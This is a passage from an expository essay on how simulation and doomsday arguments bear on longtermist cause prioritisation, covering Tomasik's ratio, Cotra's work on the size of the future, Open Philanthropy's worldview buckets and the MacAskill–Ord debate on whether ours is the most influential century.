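Hanson made a related suggestion in 2007 in response to *Pascal's Mugging*, a puzzle Yudkowsky published that year. In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our simulated world to kill an unimaginably large number of people. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can name a number so large that, for any ordinary small probability that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths still outweigh everything else you care about.

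Hanson proposed that if X people exist, only a handful of them can each have sole control over the fate of all the rest, so your chance of being one of that handful is roughly one in X. In Pascal's mugging, the more lives the mugger mentions, the less likely it is that you can save them, and this lower probability cancels the higher stakes. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, applied the penalty to humanity. He supposed that the galaxies we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of all of it depends on the 10^11 or so humans who have lived. If each future life includes about ten decisions of similar weight, the prior chance of being in such a position is about 10^11 × 10 / 10^80, or 10^-68. Yudkowsky thought we could still believe we are in that position, because only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to people who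 look around and find themselves on Earth before space colonisation. He argued that this observation is strong enough evidence to overcome the penalty.

Simulations weaken that evidence. If your experience of the room occurs in 10^20 simulations for every time it occurs outside one, your probable influence is 10^20 times smaller. Yudkowsky noted that this influence could still be large, because with 10^80 centuries at stake, the reduction leaves the equivalent of 10^60 centuries.

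Yudkowsky was less happy with what the penalty implies about the mugger. Someone who applies it rigidly must keep calling the mugger a liar even after he has torn open the sky to prove his powers. On a less strict reading, this evidence counts. If the sky is a billion times more likely to tear open when the mugger is honest, the chance that he is honest rises from one in X to a billion in X, where X is the number of lives he promises to save. Paying him then saves a billion lives in expectation, however large X is. Yudkowsky found this suspiciously clever but had no better proposal.

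Tomasik thought that the simulation argument produced the same effect without a special rule. A universe with enough computing power for one honest mugger would also contain a great many people facing liars, pranks and hallucinations, and their number would grow with the computing power. He applied the same reasoning to Earth. Perhaps a few tens of billions of people over the next few centuries really can shape the whole future, but simulated people who wrongly believe that they can may far outnumber them.

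### Stafforini's three cases

Five days after Yudkowsky's post, Stafforini (2013) made the point on a forum for utilitarians in *The simulation argument and human extinction*. He considered each of the three possibilities in Bostrom's argument. If civilisations like ours almost never reach maturity, we are doomed to die out soon, and there is little to gain from preventing any one disaster. If we live in a simulation, the simulators would plausibly restart it soon after we killed ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as utilitarians usually suppose only if mature civilisations never simulate their ancestors.

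The case of near-certain doom has the same structure as a later argument in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), that reducing the risk of extinction is much less valuable if one believes that risk is high. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, for ever, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five, a gain of only one century. But if the danger is concentrated in the next few decades and falls sharply afterwards, surviving them could gain humanity millions of years. Stafforini's conclusion therefore holds only if the danger keeps returning or nobody can reduce it.

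The restart is also doubtful compensation, because it might replace the lost future but does nothing for the people who died. One forum member added that our world might develop into something large and valuable even inside a simulation, while its replacement might not.

Aron Vallinder thought the argument was too weak to matter in practice. If you give each of Bostrom's three possibilities a probability of one-third, the value of preventing extinction falls to a third. When the future is worth 10^30 times as much as the present, a factor of three doesn't change what you should do first. Hanson's advice to live for today has the same weakness, since giving a 90% probability to living in a short simulation reduces the expected value of the future only tenfold.

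### Joining the doomsday argument

A LessWrong commenter made the argument harder to dismiss by connecting it to the doomsday argument. The doomsday argument implies that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, although there seems to be little other reason to expect this. The commenter suggested that this conflict could be resolved if humanity survived and later ran many simulations of its past, including ours. Most people at our point in history would then live in simulations that soon stop, while civilisation as a whole continues. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, also finds that the simulation argument fits a version of the doomsday argument that predicts doom for people in our simulation but not for everyone like us.

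So far this is a reason to value long-term work less. But the commenter added that if the people in these simulations think alike, they will also act alike. When you help somebody, vast numbers of your counterparts do the same, so ordinary kindness may also have astronomical benefits. The argument therefore raises the value of short-term work too, and its effect is no longer limited to a factor of three.

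Someone in the same discussion put rough numbers on this, assuming that future experiences are 100 times as intense as ours, that affecting them is a million times harder, and that one in 10,000 future minds is a simulated person who seems to live in our time. On these assumptions, long-term and short-term work are equally valuable, since 100 × 10^-6 / 10^-4 = 1.

### Tomasik's ratio

Tomasik's 2016 paper turned this into a full calculation. He measures experience in a unit equal to what a typical human experiences in a year, with animals counting for less according to the complexity of their minds. The calculation needs five quantities:

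| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | All the experience on Earth in the next century or two, human and animal |
| N | All the experience that an average civilisation about to colonise space will go on to produce |
| T | How many times more it matters to influence a unit of that future experience than a unit of present experience |
| D | How much less effective an action is when it aims at the far future instead of the near term |
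| F | The share of N that goes to detailed simulations of whole planets about to colonise space |

T may be large because digital minds could have more intense feelings and be easier to change for the better. D is a fraction below 1 because plans for the far future are more likely to fail or backfire. F leaves out simulations of only a few people, like Hanson's party.

For every E units of experience on a real planet at our stage, there are N × F units on simulated ones. If you could be anyone in that total, the chance that you are on a real planet is:

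P(real) = E / (E + N × F)

This assumes that simulators choose planets roughly in proportion to how common they are, so that ours is not an unusual favourite.

Now consider an action aimed at the far future. On a real planet it can affect N units, each worth T, with effectiveness D. Tomasik assumes that it achieves nothing in a simulation, because few simulations would run that far. A simulated civilisation that built a planet-sized computer would probably need another computer at least that large to run it. The expected value of the action is therefore:

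L = P(real) × N × T × D

An action aimed at the near term affects E units whether the planet is real or simulated, provided that the simulation includes most of Earth's people and animals and lasts a few decades. Its value is simply S = E. Dividing L by S and simplifying gives:

L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

If the ratio is above 1, far-future work is better. If it is below 1, short-term work is.

### Putting in numbers

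Tomasik estimated T at 10^4. Most future experience might be no more intense than ours, but if even 0.01% of it were 10^8 times as intense, the average would be about 10^4.

He set D at 10^-3, the product of two discounts. The first discount, 0.1, is for not knowing which actions help. You might be 75% confident that a plan will reduce the number of wild animals in the short run, which leaves a 25% chance of making things worse and a net advantage of 50 percentage points. On questions about the far future, he thought his confidence was more like 53%, a net advantage of 6 points. The second discount, 0.01, is for the chance that later generations or their machines will undo whatever we achieve.

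He chose 10^-6 for F. He assumed a 0.05% chance that advanced civilisations devote 20% of their experience to simulating the past, which gives an average of 10^-4. He also assumed that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before space colonisation. He set all three figures higher than he thought most likely, because rare extreme cases raise the average.

E/N is perhaps 10^-30 or less, so it disappears beside F:

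L/S ≈ 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7

Far-future work still comes out 10^7 times better. Without any simulations, F would be 0 and the ratio would be 10^4 × 10^-3 × 10^30, or 10^31. The simulation argument therefore lowers the ratio by 24 orders of magnitude but doesn't change which work takes priority.

Other inputs can favour short-term work. If future experience matters only ten times as much as ours (T = 10), our influence on it is a hundred times weaker than Tomasik assumed (D = 10^-5), and civilisations spend a thousandth of their experience on planets like ours (F = 10^-3), then the ratio is 0.1 and short-term work is ten times better. Tomasik thought long-term work would probably still come out ahead after more careful study, though by far less than many effective altruists had supposed.

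It does not help here to point out that the future could be even larger than we think, which is the usual reply to doubts about longtermism. The table keeps Tomasik's figures for T and D and changes only the size of the future.

| Future experience compared with the near term (N/E) | L/S with no simulations | L/S with F = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^4 | about 10^4 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
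| 10^10 | 10^11 | about 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | about 10^7 |
| 10^50 | 10^51 | about 10^7 |

A civilisation with ten times the computing power has ten times as much at stake, but at the same F it also simulates ten times as many people like us. Your chance of being unsimulated falls by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The ratio can never exceed T × D / F.

### One person or all one's copies

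The calculation so far has treated F as known, but we don't know whether anyone will ever simulate planets like ours. The result depends heavily on how we handle that uncertainty.

Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, defended long-term work with a comparison that Tomasik quotes. He argued that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even though nearly everyone who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right. Similarly, you might act as though you live in the unsimulated world, since you can affect the whole future only there.

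Suppose E is 1, N is 10^30, and there is a 99% chance that F is 10^-6 and a 1% chance that nobody runs such simulations. Short-term work is worth 1 in both cases. Far-future work is worth 10^7 if there are simulations, as before, and 10^31 if there are none. Its average value is about 10^29, nearly all of it from the 1% chance of no simulations. Someone reasoning as one person under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) should therefore side with Vassar, and would have to be almost certain of simulations before Tomasik's ratio of 10^7 applied.

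Tomasik replies that this misunderstands the choice. In the spirit of Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, he treats you as choosing for all your copies at once. If there is one unsimulated copy of you and F is 10^-6, there are also 10^24 simulated copies (N × F / E). If all the copies work on the far future, only the unsimulated one achieves anything, so the total is 10^31 with or without simulations. If all the copies do short-term good, the total is 1 without simulations and about 10^24 with them. At a 1% chance of simulations, short-term work is worth about 10^22 on average, so the ratio of long-term to short-term value is 10^31 / 10^22 = 10^9.

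| Chance that F is 10^-6 (otherwise 0) | L/S, choosing as one person | L/S, choosing for all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| 99% | 10^29 | 10^7 |
| 1% | 10^31 | 10^9 |
| 0.01% | 10^31 | 10^11 |

Tomasik says that his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, such as 1% or 0.01%. The last column supports this, because dividing the probability by a hundred multiplies the ratio by only a hundred, which leaves it far below 10^31. In the table, his two methods, one based on SSA and the other on copies, agree only when F is certain, though he was struck that they led to the same formula.

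Someone who rejects Armstrong's approach can reach the last column by using the self-indication assumption (SIA). At a 1% prior chance of simulations, SIA gives odds of 10^22 to 1 in favour of them, because they contain so many more people in your situation. Your chance of being unsimulated is then about 10^-22, and multiplying that by 10^31 gives 10^9 again. Someone who follows Armstrong but cares about the average good done per copy ends up back in the middle column. Averaging is awkward for a longtermist, since the usual case for the far future depends on adding up lives.

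The argument also requires the copies to make the same choices. Tomasik expects simulations to differ in many small ways, but he thinks a brain would usually make the same decisions even if a few neurons fired differently. If quantum effects in the brain matter, an exact simulation might take too much computing power, and you could be running one of many slightly different programs with no way to tell which. Tomasik shows that the formula still holds if you give equal odds to each program you might be. But if every simulated person decides separately, nobody's kindness is multiplied, and an SSA user who is unsure about F should again agree with Vassar. This gap in the argument seems more serious to me than any doubt about the exact figures.

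Some people doubt that helping a million identical copies of a person is much better than helping one. Their view would favour long-term work, because the far future would presumably contain more variety. Tomasik answers with an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible experience already happens somewhere, so if duplicates did not count, nothing we did could add pain or pleasure to the world, which seems absurd.

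Choosing for all copies also means accepting the kind of bet that critics of longtermism dislike. If the chance of simulations is 0.01%, almost all the expected value of short-term work comes from a possibility that is probably false. Tomasik does not consider this a strong case of Pascal's mugging, because he thinks it reasonably likely that advanced civilisations will run many simulations of Earth. Someone who ignores small chances of vast benefits would disregard the copies, but would also have to disregard much of the case for long-term work.

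### How large F could be

Everything now depends on F, and critics have mostly argued that 10^-6 is far too high. With T × D at 10, as in Tomasik's estimate, these are the ratios for other values:

| F | L/S |
|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^4 |
| 10^-6 | 10^7 |
| 10^-10 | 10^11 |
| 10^-20 | 10^21 |

F would be tiny if simulators let their worlds run far into the future, as Bradbury expected. Tomasik imagines a civilisation that runs two simulations, each a fifth as long as its own history. If the time before space colonisation contains only 10^-20 of the experience in each, F is at most about 10^-20. He thinks most simulations will be short because they need fewer resources, long ones drift away from the history that simulators want to study, and the years just before colonisation are especially interesting because so much depends on them. He also notes that most computer processes and companies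 do not last long.

But F is a share of experience, so short simulations can be numerous without making F large. If there are a million short simulations for every long one, but the long one contains 10^20 times as much experience, long futures still contain nearly all simulated experience. Tomasik's comparison with companies therefore supports his case less than his argument about the computation required, which gives simulators a reason not to run long futures at all.

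An effective altruist made a similar objection on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They argued that if the future contains 10^30 times as much experience as this century, most simulated experience will probably be of the far future too, so F could be about as small as E/N, which is about 10^-30. The ratio would then return to 5 × 10^30. On this view simulations hardly matter, because a good deed would have about one simulated counterpart instead of 10^24.

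Others looked for an upper limit on the share of simulated people who would seem to live in our time. About 107 billion people had been born by 2011, and 7 billion of them were alive, so if simulators ran the whole of human history each time, the share would be at most about 7 in 107. A LessWrong commenter suggested that simulators could get around this limit by running history up to 1800, saving it, and starting many slightly different versions from there.

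Arguments that F is probably tiny are weaker than they seem, at least for someone who chooses for all copies, because what matters then is the average over all the values F might have. If you are 99.9999% sure that F is about 10^-30 but allow one chance in a million that it is 10^-3, the average is 10^-9 and the ratio is 10^10. Tomasik also suggests a floor for F, because a few civilisations might value accurate simulations of the past for their own sake, however much computing power they had. He guesses that this would keep F above 10^-15 or 10^-20. At that floor the ratio would be between 10^16 and 10^21, and the far future would matter far more.

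### What we can know about the simulators

A member of the EA Forum raised Finney's complaint about motives again, pointing out that the typical simulated being so far is a character in a video game, such as one of the insect-like zerglings in StarCraft. A zergling could learn almost nothing about human purposes by studying its surroundings, and we may be equally unable to learn our simulators' purposes. If our simulators also live in a simulation, the people who ultimately decide are stranger still. On this view, F has no meaningful value, so any figure for it is arbitrary.

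The objection is strong against Hanson's detailed advice, which requires guessing what amuses the simulators. It is weaker against Tomasik, who needs only the share of experience that goes to planets like ours. Refusing to estimate that share does not make it zero. T and D also depend on what unknown minds will do over billions of years, so someone who refuses to guess F should be equally reluctant to say how much good long-term work does. Tomasik replies similarly to people who find the simulation argument too weird, saying that it is also weird to think we can predictably influence computers the size of galaxy clusters.

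Vallinder suggested that simulators might create worlds like ours to find out how civilisations avoid disaster. That motive would favour long-term work, because research on existential risk inside a simulation could then help the world outside. Tomasik doubted that superintelligent simulators would need our help. He argued that even if they did, they would learn little from one world among very many, just as a single answer adds little to a survey of 5,000 people, and that we might not share their aims.

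Other facts about the simulators could reduce the value of short-term work. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, especially among wild animals, and one way to do that is to shrink their habitat. But if simulators use most of their computing power to simulate animals' brains, a world with 10% fewer animals would take less power to run. They might use the freed power to run more worlds like it, leaving total suffering about the same. He calls this worrying, though he thinks simulators who want only a fixed number of worlds for research would use the freed power for something else.

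Another difficulty is that some simulations may contain only a few people. With the resources needed to simulate one world with seven billion minds, a simulator could run seven billion worlds with one mind each. In those worlds, gifts to distant strangers help nobody. Tomasik doubts that such simulations are common, partly because it is hard to fake your friends' behaviour without simulating them, and hard to simulate them without also simulating their friends. He allows that the possibility may justify giving slightly more weight to people close to you.

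### Shutdown as a risk in itself

The danger of a shutdown accumulates when simulated civilisations run simulations of their own, according to *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, a 2014 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A disaster at any level destroys all the worlds below it, and most worlds are near the bottom. If each level had a 1% chance of ending in a given century, a world with ten levels above it would face almost a 10% chance of ending because a level above it ended.

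Saad considers simulation shutdown a neglected catastrophic risk and thinks we should not dismiss efforts to reduce it as hopeless. He argues that the risk weakens the case for long-term work whether or not anyone can reduce it. He also connects it to the lack of visible alien civilisations. If few civilisations in our universe have become advanced, few could have triggered a shutdown, so the fact that the universe is still running is little evidence that becoming advanced is safe.

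### Work on AI risk

These arguments bear on how much would be lost if AI caused a disaster, and on whether someone who wants to do good should work on preventing one or on something with quicker results. None of them changes the probability that AI will cause a disaster.

Tomasik's example of far-future work is persuading people that it would be wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals, so his figure of 10^7 is not an estimate for AI safety work. Because he gives priority to reducing suffering, he would probably prefer that nobody colonised space. He acknowledges that people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount, because the benefit of a civilisation's survival is less likely to be lost than the benefit of its adopting better values. Dropping his discount of 0.01 for later reversals raises D to 0.1 and the ratio to 10^9. He based that discount partly on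 the possibility that human-level AI was generations away, which fewer people would assume in 2026.

Preventing an AI disaster is also short-term work if the disaster could happen within a few decades. If an AI would otherwise kill everyone in thirty years, a project that lowers the chance of this by one in a million saves about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, not counting anyone in later centuries. In Tomasik's framework, copies of the project would save people in every simulated Earth that runs long enough. The argument therefore counts much more against long-term projects that do nothing for people alive now than against work on dangers those people may live to see.

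Preventing a disaster would benefit simulated people less if Bostrom was right in 2001 that simulators often stop a world when its inhabitants become posthuman. Safe superintelligence might then trigger the shutdown, and those people would gain only the time until it happened. If simulators are instead curious about how civilisations handle AI, as Bradbury suggested, they have a reason to keep the simulation running.

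Few effective altruists seem to have changed their priorities because of the argument alone, although Open Philanthropy later considered it when comparing causes. Tomasik favoured a mixture of short-term work, long-term work and research on questions like this one. The EA Forum member who had recommended his paper as a reason to pay more attention to near-term benefits, such as those of chicken welfare campaigns, was still giving all their donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which they described as essentially paying for AI safety work.

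## Anthropic arguments in priority-setting, 2017 to 2022

Open Philanthropy had a multibillion-dollar fortune to give away, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, judged that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Risks from advanced AI became one of Open Philanthropy's main causes. Part of the case for this work depended on how many people might live in the future. If that number was large enough, reducing AI risk could seem more valuable than anything else the money could fund. An argument that the future is smaller than it looks, or that we have little influence over it, could therefore in principle change how a great deal of money was spent.

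### Worldviews and diminishing returns

Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, used an example about hens to explain why causes are hard to compare. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to make companies give up eggs from caged hens spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, and $100 buys 10,000. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's life should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times better than the charity, while someone who thinks that hens do not suffer in a way that matters should think them worthless. Very few views in between make the two options about equally good.

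Karnofsky used the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He proposed to put substantial money behind every worldview that seemed highly plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that spending ten times as much on a cause such as AI risk would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others, and enough money to give each a single share. Spreading the money achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all behind the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10.

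This result holds only if the worldviews are roughly comparable. In the same example, concentrating the money is better if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. If it is 1,000 times as good, concentrating the money achieves 2,000 units and spreading it achieves only 1,009. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. Longtermists think theirs is that much better, because they expect the future to be perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present.

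Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, therefore proposed dividing the money into buckets, each with its own way of judging grants, instead of comparing everything on one scale. The main buckets matched a longtermist worldview and two "near-termist" worldviews, which count benefits over the next few decades, either to people alone or to animals as well.

Karnofsky was unsure about longtermism. He saw a more than 10% chance that civilisation, if it survived the next few centuries, could become extremely large, very good and much safer from catastrophe. He also saw a more than 10% chance that he would eventually believe preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. If moral views were compared on a single scale, that 10% chance alone would multiply the value of preventing extinction by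 a hundred billion on average, and the whole budget would go to longtermist work. Karnofsky resisted this conclusion because he doubted that moral views could be compared in a common unit. He also thought that some people reject longtermism because they distrust such calculations, so using one to settle the matter would beg the question. His third reason was that a funder would find it hard to learn from its mistakes if nobody could observe its results.

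Karnofsky expected longtermist work to receive at least half of the money, and "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations, about 10%. He also wanted the worldviews to make bargains, as if they were people who had each received a share before knowing anything about the world. For example, they might have agreed that longtermists would get more money if the risk of extinction turned out to be high and less if it was low. He thought longtermism would gain from such bargains because, if his organisation was right about transformative AI, the present was "something of an outlier" in the chances it offered to improve the long-term future.

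### Cotra's project on the size of the future

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI progress used the evolution anchor, also studied how large the future might be. She described this work to host Rob Wiblin in a January 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

She began with engineering. After reading papers and talking to people who had studied space travel, she found it hard to defend the prediction that human bodies would travel to other stars in large ships. Sending small ships with computers running AI or uploaded human minds required fewer assumptions. Doubts about whether even this is possible make little difference to the expected size of the future, since a 50% chance that nobody ever reaches another star only halves it.

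Cotra explained the doomsday argument with a version of God's coin toss, in which God creates either ten people or ten billion, each in a numbered box. If you are in box 3, you should be almost certain that there are only ten people under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), but only 50% confident under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

She disliked the conclusions of both rules. SSA makes doom close to unavoidable on almost no evidence, while SIA makes it certain that the universe is infinite, whatever physicists find. She thought SIA might even imply a universe "tiled" with copies of Wiblin talking to her on Skype, since that universe would contain the most people with his experiences. She leaned towards SIA, as her colleague Joe Carlsmith later did, but she offered no new argument for it and admitted that she leaned that way partly because she wanted a normal answer in the boxes case.

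She used the simulation argument to set a limit on how much more the future can matter than the present. The limit is 1/F, where F is the fraction of its resources that a future civilisation devotes to simulating people who seem to live at our time. This is Tomasik's ratio without his adjustments for how intense future experience is and how well we can influence it. If F is 0.1%, the future can matter at most 1,000 times as much as the present, however large the future is.

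Cotra did not think that doubts about the simulators' motives could remove the limit. If the future could hold 10^40 people, ignoring simulations requires putting their probability near one in 10^40, and she thought it very hard to be that sure. Even a one in ten million chance of a great deal of simulation lowers the ratio from 10^40 to about ten million. If simulators would use only a millionth of their resources in this way, the average fraction of resources used for simulation is one in 10^13 and the ratio is 10^13, still far below 10^40.

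As with Tomasik's ratio, inferring a small ratio from a small probability works for someone who uses SIA or who chooses for all their copies at once, but not for someone who reasons as one person under SSA. So Cotra's leaning towards SIA let her reject the doomsday argument but made the simulation argument harder to reject.

The simulation hypothesis appealed to Cotra partly because it would explain why we seem to live at a suspiciously special time, just before our descendants could claim a vast and empty universe, and why we see no aliens. But she could not say what to do about it. If we are simulated, the main effect of everything we do might be to change how much computing power our world uses, and what the simulators do with the rest. Cotra wondered whether people should try to align AI with human goals, or use it to find out what the simulators want and whether to cooperate with them.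 An AI that does not share our aims might look less bad, or bad in a different way, if most of what matters lies outside the simulation. She said that she was not the person to work this out.

Cotra gave up on the project without preparing it for publication. Her account of how it affected her is more about her own limits than about the future. She compared following philosophical arguments to riding a train to "crazy town". Near-termists get off before the stop where preventing existential risk is all that matters. Longtermists stay on, but the doomsday argument, the simulation argument and the ethics of infinite worlds are further along. Cotra was most eager to commit fully to longtermism before the project. Afterwards she still expected to spend most of her energy on existential risk, but she had found a stop where she wanted to get off, and she had more sympathy for people who had left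 the train one stop earlier.

Cotra had a similar worry about bargains between worldviews. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, a longtermist would have offered to give up nearly all influence in smaller universes in return for more influence in the largest possible one, where the most is at stake. Our universe could have been far larger, so the bargain, taken literally, would now oblige longtermists to hand over almost all their money. Cotra suggested that bargains might decide about a quarter of the budget, and that this extreme version should decide only part of that quarter.

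Her discomfort with the conclusion is understandable, but it does not identify a false premise, and her position gives no figure by which to discount the future. It does give a reason for modesty. The belief in an enormous future that makes longtermism compelling is also a premise of the simulation argument, so someone who accepts only the longtermist conclusion needs a reason for not accepting the other. Wiblin said he had stopped thinking about simulations because he could not see how they should change what he did. That justifies doing other work, but it gives no reason to believe that the stakes are as large as they first appeared.

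### What happened to the budgets

No public record links any budget to these arguments. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy had decided by late 2017 to direct most of its giving to causes other than global health and development. Karnofsky explained the decision a few months later by citing uncertainty about ethics and method, the neglect of catastrophic risks and the importance of AI. He did not use the doomsday or simulation argument.

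In the podcast interview, Cotra said that the organisation was moving from three large buckets to perhaps 10 or 20 smaller ones. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each in its own terms, and would also consider whether it gave useful feedback, carried a risk of self-deception or felt like Pascal's mugging. These considerations could let worries about strange arguments affect decisions, but Cotra did not say that anthropic arguments had changed any allocation. She doubted that the most longtermist staff would give longtermism more than twice the share that the least longtermist staff would.

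Funding for near-term causes rose sharply in the year of the interview. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million the year before. The first reason Open Philanthropy gave for the increase was that GiveWell had found many more cost-effective opportunities, so the increase need not mean a retreat from longtermism.

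Research was the only spending that clearly came from the anthropic debate. Open Philanthropy paid for Xu's paper on SIA and the Great Filter, and Cotra said she was interested in funding more people to think about simulations, which she called perhaps the most neglected question in global priorities relative to its importance. Since then the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has based its AI spending on its expectations about the technology. It gave more than $1 billion in total in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its president has since written that transformative AI may arrive soon, and it is expanding its work on AI and biosecurity in response.

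### MacAskill's case against a pivotal century

Karnofsky's remark that the present was an outlier expressed a common belief among longtermists. Most of them took seriously the idea that this century is the most influential there will ever be. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, argued in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) that they gave this idea too much credence. He estimated that many of the longtermists he knew put its probability above 30%.

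William MacAskill called one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, to be spent on direct work, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. The definition covers both how much is at stake and how well people understand what to do about it. The practical question was whether to spend money now or save it for people who could use it better later.

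MacAskill gave two main reasons for the belief. The first, which he associated mostly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people will probably build human-level AI this century, that it will quickly become superintelligent, and that whoever controls it, or the AI itself if nobody does, will then determine the whole future. The second is that we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent this, and that the risk will later fall to a very low level. AI is central to the first reason, and many longtermists consider it the greatest danger in the second.

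MacAskill weighed this against a very low starting probability. Stars may go on forming for about a trillion years. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, its expected length is at least 0.0001 × 10^12 = 10^8 years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. He allowed that the last centuries are less likely to be the most influential because fewer people come after them. Counting only the first tenth of the total gives one in 100,000.

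Raising the probability of a belief from one in 100,000 to one in ten would take evidence about 10,000 times as probable if the belief is true as if it is false. For a clinical trial result at the usual threshold of statistical significance, that factor is about three, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill thought that informal arguments about future technology could not be thousands of times as strong as the evidence from a good trial.

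MacAskill reached a similar answer by asking how often people would be wrong. Suppose that in only one of the past hundred centuries people would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive one. He thought this generous, given the beginnings of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. Such evidence is then at most 100 times as likely in the true decisive century as in another, so it raises the probability that ours is decisive from one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000. After allowing for other signs that our time is unusual, such as how early we live and how fast the economy is growing, he put his final estimate between 0.1% and 1%, and called these figures made-up and unstable.

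In reply to the objection that many improbable things happen, MacAskill compared the claim that we live at the most important moment in history to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the last ace. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, but this one would make us suspect that nobody had shuffled it. If we seem to live at such a moment, we should likewise suspect our reasoning, because we notice current events more easily than distant ones and would like people to take extinction seriously.

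MacAskill gave two further arguments. First, people's influence seems to have grown over time because their knowledge has. A longtermist in 1600, or even in 1990, knew nothing of the risks from AI and would have done better to pass resources on to us. We should likewise expect later people to understand much more than we do. Second, descendants who run simulations would probably be most interested in the decisive period of their history, so the more pivotal our time looks, the more likely it is that we are in a simulation, where work on AI safety may achieve little. MacAskill preferred a more mundane explanation, that the arguments for a pivotal century are not very strong.

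He still saw a case for work on extinction. He thought that even a 0.1% chance that the claim was true might justify spending significant resources as if it were, because so much would depend on it. But he wanted longtermists to seriously consider saving money, recruiting others and doing basic research instead.

### Ord's reply about the prior

In a comment under MacAskill's post, Toby Ord agreed that informal evidence probably could not overcome a prior of one in 100,000. But he thought the prior itself was wrong, because events such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once. If each century has the same chance of bringing such an event, given that none has happened yet, the event is more likely to come in an earlier century than a later one.

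That chance is unknown. A classic rule from the mathematician Laplace starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is then 1 / (n + 2). Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about one in 2,000 for the next century. Ord preferred a variant that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, which halves the chance to one in 4,000.

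Ord also thought that history should be measured in people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the next century is about a twentieth of human history so far. That makes the chance of a first decisive event in that century about 5%, or 2.5% on the variant. He noted that Gott's version of the doomsday argument leads to the same kind of prior.

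This table shows that the choice of prior determines the conclusion. It applies MacAskill's two benchmarks for the strength of evidence, a factor of 3 and a factor of 100, to each prior.

| Prior that this century is decisive | After evidence worth a factor of 3 | After evidence worth a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (MacAskill, all centuries) | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, first tenth) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
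| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 0.15% | 5% |
| 2.5% (Ord, counting people, variant) | 7% | 72% |
| 5% (Ord, counting people) | 14% | 84% |

Someone unsure which prior to use ends up much closer to Ord. Weighting his 5% prior at only one in ten gives a combined prior of about 0.5%, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises that to about a third.

MacAskill answered that he and Ord were asking different questions. Ord's rule estimates when a decisive event will happen, while MacAskill wanted to know who is best placed to influence the future. The rule gives wrong answers to his question. By the same rule, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance that nobody stronger would ever live, even knowing that billions of people would follow. If there will be exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of being the most influential that add up to three-quarters, though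 one of them must be the most influential. Its answer also depends on whether you start counting with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution.

Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty, or where the total population is known. But he objected that MacAskill's prior would make extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century almost impossible before we look at any evidence. If either happened, hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that this century or the next was the most influential, so a tiny prior for that claim implies a tiny prior for extinction or lock-in. He compared this with the Presumptuous Philosopher. The objection is strong, because MacAskill reached his low figure by assuming a chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, and that assumption leaves open whether there is also a large chance of extinction soon.

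Other commenters noticed that the past could help choose between the priors. Humans have already reached the Moon and become a large share of the world's animal mass within a tiny fraction of the time life might last, which a uniform prior would have made very unlikely. Another commenter pointed out that "firsts" and "mosts" behave differently. The first year in which anyone is named Steve should come early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Ord and MacAskill eventually agreed that earlier centuries deserve more weight, but they disagreed about how fast the weight should fall, and neither had a way to settle it.

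### Karnofsky's reply, and MacAskill's change of mind

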